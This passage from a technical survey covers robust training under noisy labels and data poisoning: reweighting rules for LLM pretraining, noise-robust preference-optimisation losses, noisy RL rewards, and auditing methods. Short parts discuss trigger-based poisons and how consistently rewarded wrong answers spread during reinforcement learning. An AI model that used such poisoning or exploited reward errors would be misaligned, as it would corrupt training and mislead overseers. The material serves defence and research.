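No method can guarantee any accuracy once half the data is bad. When less than half is bad and all we know about the clean data is a limit on its variance, an error of order σ√ε is unavoidable, so no method can improve on SEVER's bound by more than a constant factor.

Such a guarantee covers only averages, so it doesn't protect small groups. At ε = 1%, an adversary who can replace examples could relabel every member of a group that makes up 0.8% of the data, leaving no evidence of the original labels. A model could then be wrong about the whole group while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

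Guarantees about triggered inputs are possible if they depend on the number of poisons instead of the rate. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* lists combining the predictions of several models as one defence. Suppose 1,000 models each train on a separate part of the data and then vote. If an attacker adds 250 poisons without changing how the rest of the data is divided, at most 250 models change. An answer that leads by more than 500 votes must then be the one the clean data would have given, even if the input contains a trigger. But each model trains on only a thousandth of the data, which rules the method out for pretraining large language models.

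## Applying the rules to language models

Language models train in several stages, and the unit that is assigned a loss or a score differs between stages. A weight applies to the whole unit, so the choice of unit limits what any rule can remove.

| Stage | Unit | What a weight of zero removes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Token | One prediction, although the token remains as context for later ones |
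| Pretraining | Document, or a fixed-length stretch of text | All the predictions in it |
| Pretraining | Domain, such as web text or mathematics | A whole source |
| Preference training | Two answers and a label for the better one | One comparison |
| Reinforcement learning | One answer and its score | One attempt at a task |

Suppose a 1,000-token document contains a three-token false date. If each of those three tokens has a loss of 12 and the others have a loss of 2.5, the document's average loss is only 2.53. A rule applied to whole documents would miss the date, and could remove it only by removing 997 good tokens too. The date could be caught by applying the rule to individual tokens, but this would also catch surprising but true facts.

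Liang and colleagues describe a formula that treats data selection and data mixing as special cases of weighting. Selection gives each example a weight of 0 or 1, and mixing gives every example in a domain the same weight. They credit the formula to the work behind ADAPT, a method introduced in *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*. ADAPT weights a text by its similarity to a validation set, so a large loss neither raises nor lowers its weight.

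### Giving high-loss text more weight

Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, do the opposite of outlier suppression. Their best rule gives more weight to text with a higher loss, up to a limit. It first rescales the losses to run from −1 to 1,

h = 2(ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min) − 1,

and then computes

s = min(h + 1, 1), with a weight proportional to e^(s/r).

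Each text's weight rises with its loss up to the midpoint of the loss range and is constant above it. A large r makes the weights nearly equal, so training starts with a large r and lowers it later. At r = 1, the hardest text counts e ≈ 2.7 times as much as the easiest.

The limit stops an extreme example from counting more than a moderately hard one, but the extreme example still gets the maximum weight. For the six readings, with r = 1 and the minimum and maximum taken from those readings, the rule gives an estimate of about 4.0, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

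A convergence theorem explains why the rule favours large losses. For convex losses and M examples, the average excess loss after T steps is at most a term that shrinks as 1/T, plus the average over the steps of

δ = Σ (1/M − wᵢ) · [ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓᵢ(θ*)],

where θ* is the best parameter vector. Moving weight to examples whose loss is far above its achievable value makes δ negative, which improves the bound. No weight may exceed 2/M, twice the usual amount, a condition that Sow and colleagues use to exclude worst-case rules that overfit to outliers.

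The theorem also assumes that a single θ* minimises every example's loss. This rules out examples that contradict the rest, such as the reading at 10. The rule also uses the loss itself, while the theorem uses its distance from the achievable value. Random tokens have a large loss that no model can reduce, so any extra weight they get is wasted.

The gains were modest but grew somewhat with model size. Sow and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of web text and one with 7 billion parameters on 175 billion tokens. They added no contamination to either data set. Average accuracy on 19 tasks rose from 46.6% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 51.1% for the larger one.

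In the largest of the smaller models, which had 300 million parameters, the rule lowered the logarithm of perplexity from 3.13 to 3.10 on average over seven domains, but raised it from 1.66 to 1.72 on computer code. Code had the lowest loss of the seven, so the rule gave it less weight. A different rule, which gave more weight to medium losses and less to both extremes, did worse than the plain average on log perplexity (3.19) and no better on reasoning tasks. Sow and colleagues suggest that this second rule may suit noisier data, which they did not test.

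### When to reverse the direction

In the earlier *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training*, Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2023) weighted text by its self-influence and reversed the direction of the weighting partway through training. A text's self-influence is the squared length of its gradient. They shuffled the words in 10,000 texts in each of three languages. Under a trained model, the shuffled texts had much higher self-influence on average than the originals.

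Removing the highest-scoring text before pretraining raised the F1 score on one multilingual question-answering test from 72.3 to 73.4, whereas removing the lowest-scoring text reduced it to 70.2. But filtering requires training one model to score the data and a second on the filtered data. Thakkar and colleagues therefore also computed the scores during a single run, giving high-scoring text more weight early on and less later. They argue that a large gradient early in training often means there is something to learn, while later it more often indicates noise.

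On the same test, this two-stage version raised the smaller model's score from 72.9 to 74.1 and the larger model's from 64.2 to 77.8. Without weighting, the larger model scored well below the smaller one, so much of its gain may come from correcting a poor baseline run. The method weights texts in small groups, so it can't isolate one bad document. *ToReMi* (2025) also uses two stages, with weights based on a text's topic and on how training progresses.

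In *Beyond Data Schedule*, whose results on mathematics and code appeared in the section on long training, Li and colleagues weaken high-loss domains instead. Each domain's weight is proportional to

1/√(running average of its loss),

rescaled so that the average weight stays at 1. A domain with four times the loss of another gets half the weight.

The formula comes from a two-class model in which a fraction ρ of the labels is wrong. When ρ is small, the lowest achievable loss grows in proportion to √ρ, and the typical size of the gradient noise grows with the square root of that loss. Dividing by √loss therefore makes the noise from different domains roughly equal. Li and colleagues treat this as motivation for the rule, not as a law of language models.

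In their test on web text and mathematics, the rule gave mathematics about 2.3 times the weight of web text, close to the best ratios they had found by trial. The model trained with the rule scored 39.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 38.6% for a fixed ratio of two. Sow and colleagues' rule would probably have moved the weights the other way, because mathematics had the lower loss. This fits their poorer result on code.

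Raising the weight of high-loss text makes sense when filters have already removed most of the rubbish and the model still has much to learn. Lowering it makes sense when the remaining loss comes mostly from unpredictability in the text, which is more likely late in training or with unfiltered text. Comparing the loss with that of a stronger model on the same text can help show which case applies. If the stronger model does much better, the weaker one still has something to learn, provided the stronger one has not memorised the text. Neither raising nor lowering the weight protects against fluent falsehoods or poisoned documents that have an ordinary loss.

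### Preference training and a corrected loss

After pretraining, developers commonly train a model on comparisons between answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. For a given prompt, let w be the answer labelled better and l the other one. The model gives an answer the probability π, and a frozen copy from before this stage gives it π_ref. The margin

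m = β · [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

measures how far training has shifted the model towards w relative to l, on a scale set by β. The DPO loss is

L(w,l) = −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

This is two-class cross-entropy, with σ(m) as the model's probability that w is better. A wrong label swaps the two answers, so the loss becomes L(l,w) = −ln σ(−m).

If labels flip at random with a known probability ε, a weighted difference of the two losses can cancel the errors on average. Let w and l now be in their true order, and try aL(w,l) − bL(l,w) as the new loss. Its expected value over the random flips is

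[(1−ε)a − εb] · L(w,l) + [εa − (1−ε)b] · L(l,w).

To recover the clean loss, the first bracket must equal 1 and the second 0. Solving gives a = (1−ε)/(1−2ε) and b = ε/(1−2ε), so the corrected loss is

[(1−ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)] / (1−2ε).

Robust DPO (rDPO) uses this loss, which for ε = 0.2 is (4L(w,l) − L(l,w))/3. Suppose the true order has a margin of 2, so that L(w,l) = 0.127 and L(l,w) = 2.127. A correctly labelled pair then has a corrected loss of −0.540, and a flipped pair has one of 2.794. The average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, which equals the clean loss.

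The correction works only on average and does not identify any wrong label. It also multiplies the gap between the losses of a correct and a flipped label by 1/(1−2ε), which is 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4. The corrected loss has no lower limit, so at ε = 0.2 a model that has memorised a label, even a wrong one, can keep reducing its loss by about a third of a point for every extra point of margin.

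Conservative DPO (cDPO), described in *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), adds the two terms instead of subtracting them:

(1−ε)L(w,l) + εL(l,w).

With label smoothing, the loss for any single label is lowest at σ(m) = 1−ε, or m = 1.39 for ε = 0.2, so training doesn't push the model to be more confident than that. This limits how strongly the model memorises an error, but doesn't recover the clean loss.

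### Why uniform flips do less harm than expected

If every label is equally likely to be wrong, and that chance is below one half, the better answer is still labeled as preferred most of the time. With enough data, plain DPO should therefore rank the answers correctly, but with smaller margins. The corrected loss makes the margins larger but doesn't change the ranking.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a version of this for short training runs. In their model, answers are single tokens and the prompts' internal features form two clusters. For N pairs, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero as long as

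ε ≤ ½ − O([(2+γ)/γ] · √(ln N / N)),

where γ measures how tight the clusters are, provided the clusters are also far enough apart. With γ = 1 and 10,000 pairs, the limit is about 41%, ignoring constants. Looser clusters need many more pairs.

Experiments by Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, fit this picture. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two data sets. Anthropic HH contains human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and UltraFeedback contains ratings by an AI model. Another model then judged the trained model's answers against reference answers. The win rates, in per cent, were:

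| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Corrected loss (rDPO) | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

When Nishimori and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, plain DPO's score fell by only about five points. The corrected loss did no better, even though they gave it the true flip rate.

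### Losses that let go of contradicted labels

The sigmoid loss in the table, 1 − σ(m), is half the mean absolute error for two classes. It is symmetric, so Ghosh and colleagues' proof for random label errors applies. Its gradient with respect to m has magnitude σ(m)(1−σ(m)), which approaches zero when the model strongly disagrees with the label. With 100 classes, this loss made early training slow, but that is a smaller problem here because with only two answers the model starts at σ(m) = 0.5.

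On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss scored 5.2 points higher than plain DPO with 40% of the labels flipped and 3 points higher with none flipped. More than half of its lead may therefore have little to do with the added noise, although the original labels probably contain errors too. In a simpler test, Nishimori and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 58.3% with the logistic loss that DPO uses and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss.

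Their theory allows the error rate to depend on which of the two answers is better, as when an annotator favours the answer that is shown first. Randomly swapping the order turns this bias into uniform noise. Swapping does not help with their other example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers, because the style stays with the answer in either position. They acknowledge that the theory does not cover errors that are more common when two answers are similar.

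### Worst cases over labels and weights on tokens

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply distributionally robust optimisation to the labels alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, needs an estimate q of the probability that one answer is better, such as its share of the votes. It then trains on the worst probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1−q).

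If the model favours the first answer, the worst case is q − √(ρq(1−q)), or 0 if that is negative. With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, this lowers the target from 70% to 56%. When q is 0 or 1, the permitted range has no width, so with ordinary yes-or-no labels DPO-PRO is the same as plain DPO. DPO-PRO makes the model more cautious when q expresses uncertainty, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a wrong label given with certainty.

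Kim and colleagues simulated noise by moving q towards 1−q, which made the noise appear as uncertainty and so suited their method, DPO-PRO. They report that DPO-PRO beat the alternatives at every noise level when a reward model judged the answers, but in their own results at 30% noise, its best win rate was 27.8%, below 28.2% for plain DPO and 29.1% for Dr. DPO, an older variant. DPO-PRO led at 60% noise (24.1% against 21.8% and 21.4%), but most preferences are reversed at that level, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage.

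Despite its name, Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO) applies a negative tilt to the pair losses, which reduces the influence of high-loss pairs. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced the method. After training with 40% of pairs flipped, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.3% for label smoothing. Without flips, the figures were 66.2% and 63.5%, so most of its advantage was again present on the original data.

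Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, weight single tokens, because a worse answer can still contain correct reasoning. They rank every token in a batch by the probability the model gives it, and compare the tokens at the same position t in the two answers. If F is the rank on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight is

1.5 · e^(−0.3 · [F(token t of l) − F(token t of w)]).

A token pair gets less weight if the model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one. The weights range from 1.1 to 2.0, so the rule cannot remove a token. On average, the rule also enlarges the margin, much as a higher β would, which may explain part of its gain. Tokens at the same position in two answers may also be unrelated.

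The formula approximates a theoretical rule that lowers weights where both the flip probability and the gradient are large. Over 8,752 tokens, the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the product of those two quantities, so the difference explains only about a fifth of the product's variation. In theory, when flips are uniform, weighting begins to help once ε exceeds the model's average probability of the wrong order. That probability is one half at the start of training, so weighting removes more signal than noise until the model has learned to separate most pairs.

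PORT still achieved strong results when Zhu and colleagues tested it on uniform flips and on flips that are more likely when the two answers are close in quality. With 40% noise on Anthropic HH, its win rates were 65.9% for uniform flips and 62.5% for the other kind, while plain DPO's was about 53.5% for both. With 30% flips on AlpacaFarm, PORT beat every other method with one model (67.6%, against 56.8% for plain DPO), but a filtering method was slightly ahead with a second model. The corrected loss beat plain DPO by about five points with the first model, unlike in Nishimori and colleagues' tests, so its value seems to depend on the training set-up.

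Zhu and colleagues also list wDPO, a winsorised form of DPO, as a baseline, but report no results for it in their main comparisons. Winsorising replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) instead learns a weight for each pair, much as Meta-Weight-Net does for images.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and corrects the labels. The method uses the model's current margin to classify each label as right, reversed or close to a tie, and adjusts the training signal to match. Across 57 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, it won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. Relying on the model's own margin could reinforce its mistakes, but Cho and colleagues report that the method was stable when they checked for this.

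### Where the estimates of preference noise come from

These experiments deliberately flip 20% to 40% of the labels, a range often presented as realistic. Im and Li support this range by citing two papers, from 2024 and 2025, that estimate the noise in Anthropic's HH data at above 25%. Preference data has no verified correct labels, so such estimates must come from comparing the labels with judgements by other people or a model. They therefore measure disagreement, only some of which is error.

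If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, a single vote will differ from the majority 30% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake. Adding artificial flips to labels that already contain errors also makes the total noise higher than the stated rate. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, randomly flipping 40% of all labels leaves 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45% wrong.

### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

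In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a checker or a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a checker gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects, and that it accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. The average score is a for wrong answers and 1−b for right ones. As long as a + b is below 1, right answers still score higher on average, so random errors weaken the learning signal without reversing it.

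On difficult tasks the signal can still be very noisy. Suppose 5% of the answers are right, and the checker accepts wrong answers with probability a = 0.1 and rejects right ones with probability b = 0.2. It then accepts right answers amounting to 4% of the total and wrong answers amounting to 9.5%, so about 70% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

Clipping does little to limit the influence of wrong scores when every score is 0 or 1, because there are no extreme values to cap. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, instead clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of what the model wrote. Like clipping the batch gradient, this limits how far one update can move the model, whether the score was right or wrong.

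Filtering can help if it adds information. Suppose an answer must also pass a second checker, which has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes. In the same example, the share of wrong answers among those accepted falls from 70% to 23%, although the two checkers together reject 36% of the right answers. If the second checker makes the same mistakes as the first, it removes no additional wrong answers.

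Consistent errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to produce them. Suppose one kind of wrong answer always scores 1, all other answers average 0.4, and each training step multiplies an answer's probability by e^(0.1 × score) before rescaling. If these wrong answers start at 1% of the total, they make up half of it after about 77 steps. Because training itself raises the contamination rate, a trimming fraction set at the start soon becomes too small.

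Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO with plain DPO on a related problem, in which a language model writes the reward function. The task was to decide which people in a maternal-health programme should get live phone calls. An AI judge supplied 9,500 comparisons between reward functions, based on the decisions they led to. With 30% noise, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of the final comparisons and plain DPO won 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO won only 35.3% and plain DPO won 55.0%. Adding noise should not improve a method by 29 points, so the test is weak evidence for either method.

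### When disagreement looks like noise

Zhu and colleagues count disagreement between annotators as a source of noise, alongside labelling errors. This is often reasonable for factual questions. But people also disagree about tone, length, politics and acceptable risk, and their labels on these can conflict without any label being wrong.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer to a certain prompt and 30% prefer a detailed one. With many votes, and a model free to choose any margin, each loss leads to a different probability that the short answer is better:

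| Loss | Learned probability |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 70% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 58% |
| DPO-PRO with the vote shares, ρ = 0.1 | 56% |
| Corrected loss, ε = 0.3 | Rises towards 100% |
| Sigmoid loss | Rises towards 100% |

The corrected loss treats the 30% as errors and infers a unanimous preference that never existed. The sigmoid loss does the same without needing a value for ε. Both would be right if the minority votes were mistakes, but the votes alone can't show whether they were. *PLC-DPO* could also go wrong by mistaking a minority vote for a reversed label and counting it for the majority.

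Plain DPO learns the split correctly, but the model's answers don't reproduce it. Training multiplies the odds between the two answers by e^(m/β), where m is the margin. For a 70 to 30 split, m is 0.85, so with β = 0.1, the value Nishimori and colleagues used, the factor is nearly 5,000. A model that started with equal odds would almost never choose the detailed answer over the short one. DPO-PRO's smaller margin of 0.22 gives a factor of about 9. For splits closer than about 65 to 35, its margin at ρ = 0.1 is zero, and the model keeps its original preference.

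Rules that weaken or drop high-loss pairs cause a further problem when the prompt shows who is asking. A model could learn to answer two communities differently, but the smaller community's pairs will have large losses at first. Dropping these pairs removes the examples that would teach the difference, much as Co-teaching lost the rare classes of skin lesions.

Keeping the share of votes for each pair preserves more information than a single label, though it doesn't distinguish careless votes from sincere ones. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses such soft labels to weight each pair. On a planning task with 30% of labels flipped, its method won 81.1% of comparisons with a reference model, against 79.6% for DPO with yes-or-no labels.

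Asking the same people twice can distinguish random mistakes from real disagreement when a vote splits 70 to 30. If the split arises because everyone makes independent mistakes 30% of the time, a person's two answers will agree only 58% of the time. If it arises because 30% of people firmly hold the minority view, the two answers will nearly always agree.

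## Setting the threshold and checking the result

Every rule has a parameter that reflects a guess about the contamination: the fraction α to keep in trimming, the loss threshold in clipping (c) and self-paced learning (λ), the tilt t, or the fraction ε that DORO drops. Published results often make these rules look better than they would in practice, because the experimenters added the errors themselves and knew the right value. In Ma and colleagues' medical benchmark, for instance, the methods that select low-loss examples used the true error rate. Anyone who doesn't know the error rate has to check a sample by hand, estimate the rate with a model, or try several values and compare the results.

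### Checking a sample by hand

Suppose a reviewer checks a random 200 of 10,000 examples and finds 40 wrong labels. The estimated rate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.028. The 95% confidence interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or 14.5% to 25.5%.

The data set therefore probably contains between 1,450 and 2,550 wrong labels. Halving the width of the interval would take 800 checked examples. The formula is unreliable when there are few errors. For 2 errors in 200, it gives a lower limit below zero. Wilson's interval, which is more reliable for small counts, runs from 0.3% to 3.6%.

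Reviewers also make mistakes. If this one misses 10% of the wrong labels and objects to 5% of the right ones, the observed 20% equals 0.9ε + 0.05(1−ε), so the true rate ε is about 17.6%.

For trimming, α = 0.80 is a reasonable start, with further runs at 0.75 and 0.85 to cover the interval. The losses of the 200 checked examples help to set the other parameters, as long as they come from an early stage of training or from a model that never trained on those examples. Suppose 34 of the 40 wrong examples and 6 of the 160 correct ones have losses above 2. Clipping at c = 2 would then remove the influence of 20% of the data, and 85% of the examples removed would be wrong. Repeating the count at other thresholds shows how many wrong and correct examples each would remove.

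The tilt t doesn't correspond directly to a contamination rate, but the checked sample can be used to estimate how much weight a given t leaves on wrong labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, and the loss is 3.8 on those and 0.22 on the correct ones, the wrong labels get 4% of the weight at t = −0.5 and 0.7% at t = −1. Making t much more negative than that removes little additional weight and makes bad minima more likely.

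### Estimating the rate with a model

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate how many labels are wrong, and in which classes, without any verified labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier by cross-validation, so that each example's predicted probabilities come from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class j, average the predicted probability of j over the examples labelled j. This average is the threshold for class j.
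3. Count an example labelled i as a member of class j if its probability of j reaches that threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable. If none does, leave the example out.
4. Scale up the counts for each label to the number of examples that carry it, then add up the cases where i and j differ.

Suppose 1,000 images are labeled "fox", and the method counts 600 as foxes, counts 150 as dogs and leaves out 250. It then estimates that 1,000 × 150/750 = 200 of the labels are wrong. Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, so a blurred fox is no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

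In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, the default version found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Another version removes exactly as many examples from each class as the method estimates to be wrong. It found 93% to 96% of the errors, and 64% to 65% of its removals were correct, so it removed about 29% to 30% of the data. With 40% of labels wrong, the same calculation gives 46% to 49%. The estimated error rates therefore seem to have been too high. Removing the flagged examples still raised test accuracy from around 60% to 87% when 40% of labels were wrong. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, though, and excess removals would probably do more harm where some classes are small.

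On ImageNet, reviewers found a problem with 58% of 500 flagged images. Some of these showed several objects or belonged to overlapping classes. The method classified 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles, and it also revealed that the class "maillot" appears twice. Such cases call for merging or redefining classes, because trimming the images would only discard good pictures.

A hand check can correct the model's estimate. Suppose the method flags 2,500 of 10,000 examples, and a reviewer checks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged examples, finding 68 errors in the flagged group and 4 in the unflagged group. The estimated error rate is 0.25 × 68% + 0.75 × 4% = 20%, give or take 3.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would give a margin of 5.5 points.

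*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* reports that no method of ranking suspicious labels, including confident learning, was best in every case. The most reliable score averaged an example's predicted probabilities over all epochs, then compared the probability of the given label with that of the most probable other label. Computing this score takes one ordinary training run and no cross-validation.

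### When noisy validation labels are good enough

Comparing several parameter values requires a validation set, and often the only one available has the same kinds of error as the training data. If the errors are uniformly random, it still ranks models correctly. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the relation for k classes and a fraction η of wrong labels:

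error rate on noisy labels = η + [1 − ηk/(k−1)] · (error rate on correct labels).

This is the symmetric-loss argument from the section on clipping, applied to the error rate. With ten classes and η = 0.4, models with true error rates of 10% and 15% have measured error rates of 45.6% and 48.3% on the noisy labels. The better model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.8, so detecting it takes a larger validation set. The relation does not hold for average cross-entropy, which a few confident predictions on wrong labels can dominate.

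*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much chance can inflate a model's validation accuracy. With 1,000 noisy validation examples, measured accuracy exceeds the model's long-run accuracy on such labels by at most 4.8 percentage points, with 99% probability. For a sweep of 20 models, a margin of 6.2 points covers all of them at once. Comparisons between models on the same examples are usually somewhat more precise.

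Systematic errors can reverse the order. Suppose 40% of cats have the label "dog" and every other label is right. Model A recognises 80% of cats and calls the rest horses. Model B recognises 70% and calls the rest dogs. If the annotators' errors are otherwise random, their accuracies on the cats' noisy labels are

- A: 0.6 × 80% = 48%
- B: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

Model B looks better because its mistakes match the annotators'. Toner and Storkey prove that uniform random errors are the only kind for which selecting a model using noisy labels always gives the best one, whatever the models and data.

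For errors that depend only on the true class, Chen and colleagues prove the weaker result that a perfect classifier has the highest noisy accuracy as long as the right label is the most common one in each class. An imperfect model's true error rate can be as large as its shortfall in noisy accuracy divided by the smallest gap between the right label's frequency and any wrong label's. In the cat example that gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a model 6 points short of the best noisy accuracy could be wrong 30% of the time. If most cats had the label "dog", models that had learned this mistake would score higher on the validation set.

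Noisy validation has worked better in practice than this theory suggests. Toner and Storkey trained networks on ten noisy data sets with six losses, stopping when noisy validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs. In 93% of the combinations, the result was at least as good as with clean validation labels, or the uncertainty ranges overlapped. That criterion is generous, since one overlapping pair was 54 ± 28% against 75 ± 1%. But for decision trees trained with 42% systematic errors, the depth that looked best on noisy labels had an accuracy 18% below the best available. A neural network on the same data did not have this problem, and Toner and Storkey cannot fully explain the difference.

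In Ma and colleagues' results, accuracy depended heavily on which epoch was chosen. On tissue images with 50% random label errors, ordinary training reached 93.8% accuracy at its best epoch, 93.0% at the epoch with the best noisy validation accuracy, and 52.3% over the last few epochs. On blood cells, where 50% of the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the image, the corresponding figures for one robust loss were 86.8%, 76.2% and 51.0%. Choosing the epoch by noisy validation was far better than training to the end in both cases, but on the blood cells it gave an accuracy 10.6 points below that of the best epoch.

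Some stopping rules need no validation set. Label Wave, for example, counts the training examples whose predicted class changes between epochs and stops training at the first minimum of that count. But these rules have settings too. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compares 16 rules that use neither clean labels nor held-out data, but it uses clean validation labels to rank them and select the best. Someone without such labels might have picked a worse rule.

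### DORO's sweep and the need for group labels

Zhai and colleagues varied DORO's ε on the CelebA photographs, with α fixed at 0.2. As ε increased from zero, average accuracy fell slightly, while accuracy on the worst group rose and then fell. The best value was 0.005, which they conjecture is close to CelebA's true noise level. Larger values may instead have removed too much of the smallest group. Settling the question by hand would require checking about 4,800 examples, enough to estimate a rate of 0.5% to within 0.2 points.

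In theory, ε only has to be at least as large as the true contamination rate, but in the sweep, setting it too high hurt performance. Theory also says α should equal the share of the smallest group, 0.008, but the best value for DORO was about 0.25. DORO's advantage over CVaR looks smaller once CVaR is tuned. At α = 0.2, adding the filter to CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 49.9% to 72.2%, but CVaR with its own best α reached 66.4%.

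All these figures depend on group labels in the validation data, which Zhai and colleagues used to choose both the parameters and the final epoch. They also tried three ways of choosing the epoch without group labels. Worst-group accuracy on the test data, in per cent, was:

| Epoch chosen by | ERM | CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group validation accuracy (needs group labels) | 53.9 | 72.2 |
| Average validation accuracy | 45.8 | 45.4 |
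| Lowest CVaR | 44.8 | 39.8 |
| Lowest CVaR-DORO objective | 44.5 | 41.3 |

Zhai and colleagues consider none of the substitutes satisfactory. Without group labels, DORO's 18-point advantage disappears and plain ERM is slightly ahead. Someone who wants to protect small groups should therefore label the groups in the validation set before trying DORO. A random sample of 2,000 photographs would contain only about 16 from the smallest group, so it is better to collect a few hundred from each group separately.

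### An audit in numbers

A trimming rule can remove most of the wrong labels in a data set but also discard many correct examples of a rare class. This could happen if the 10,000 examples from the start of this section included 2,000 wrong labels and 200 correct examples of a rare class, and someone trimmed the 2,000 examples with the largest losses.

| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
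| Wrong label | 2,000 | 1,700 | 300 |
| Correct, ordinary class | 7,800 | 150 | 7,650 |
| Correct, rare class | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of labels correct | 80% | 15% | 96.25% |

Ma and colleagues judge a selection by its clean ratio, the share of kept examples that are correctly labeled, and its coverage ratio, the share of all correctly labeled examples that it keeps. Both are 96.25% here, but coverage is 98% for the ordinary classes and 25% for the rare one.

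Most of the usual checks would miss this. The rare class makes up 2.5% of the correct data, so failing on all of it would lower overall accuracy on similar test data by at most 2.5 points, and the cleaner labels could easily raise accuracy on the other classes by more than that. A reviewer who inspected 200 removed examples would find about 170 wrong ones and 15 from the rare class, and would probably conclude that the removal had worked. The original random sample of 200 would contain only about four rare examples. The removal rate by class shows the problem much more clearly, because it is 75% or more for the rare class and 20% overall.

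A high removal rate can also mean that a class has many wrong labels, so someone has to check the removed examples. If 40 mislabelled examples also carried the rare class's label and trimming removed them all, the reviewer would have 190 examples to check. Restoring the 150 correct ones would leave 8,150 examples, 96.3% of them correctly labelled, including the whole rare class. Trimming 20% within each labelled class instead would keep at least 152 of the 200 correct rare-class examples without any checking.

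### Matching the rule to the data

The table gives a first choice for common situations, based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Situation | First choice | Main risk | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7), or trimming if the rate is roughly known | The network memorises the errors late in training | Validation accuracy peaks and then falls |
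| Gross errors in numerical targets | Mild negative tilt, lowered gradually from 0 | The model settles on a cluster of outliers | The result depends on the starting point |
| Systematic label errors | Relabelling, or weights learned from a clean set | The errors have ordinary losses, so the rule keeps them | Hand checks find as many errors among kept examples as before |
| Noise together with rare groups | Two-level tilting with group labels; otherwise trimming within classes | The rule discards the rare groups | One group's removal rate is far above its checked error rate |
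| Poisons | Control over data sources; SEVER for small models and attacks on overall accuracy | The poisons look ordinary | Often none on clean test data |
| Clean labels available | Fine-tuning on them, compared with learned weights | Overfitting to the clean set | Loss rises on a second clean set |

### Checks after training

- **Compare with ERM.** Give the plain average the same early stopping, weight decay and number of trial runs as the new rule.
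- **Compute the removal rate by class.** Do the same for any other group that matters. For rules that use weights, compare each group's share of the total weight with its share of the data.
- **Inspect removed examples.** Check at least 100, and 100 kept ones for comparison. If the share of errors is about the same in both, the rule is discarding data more or less at random.
- **Repeat with several seeds.** Zhai and colleagues' confidence interval for CVaR-DORO on CelebA, from ten runs, implies that single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. The difference between two single runs would then vary by 6 or 7 points, more than the filter's entire gain over well-tuned CVaR.
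- **Repeat with a different parameter.** With 40 errors in 200, trimming 15% and 25% covers most of the confidence interval. If average accuracy barely changes but one group's accuracy collapses at 25%, the extra removals are coming from that group.
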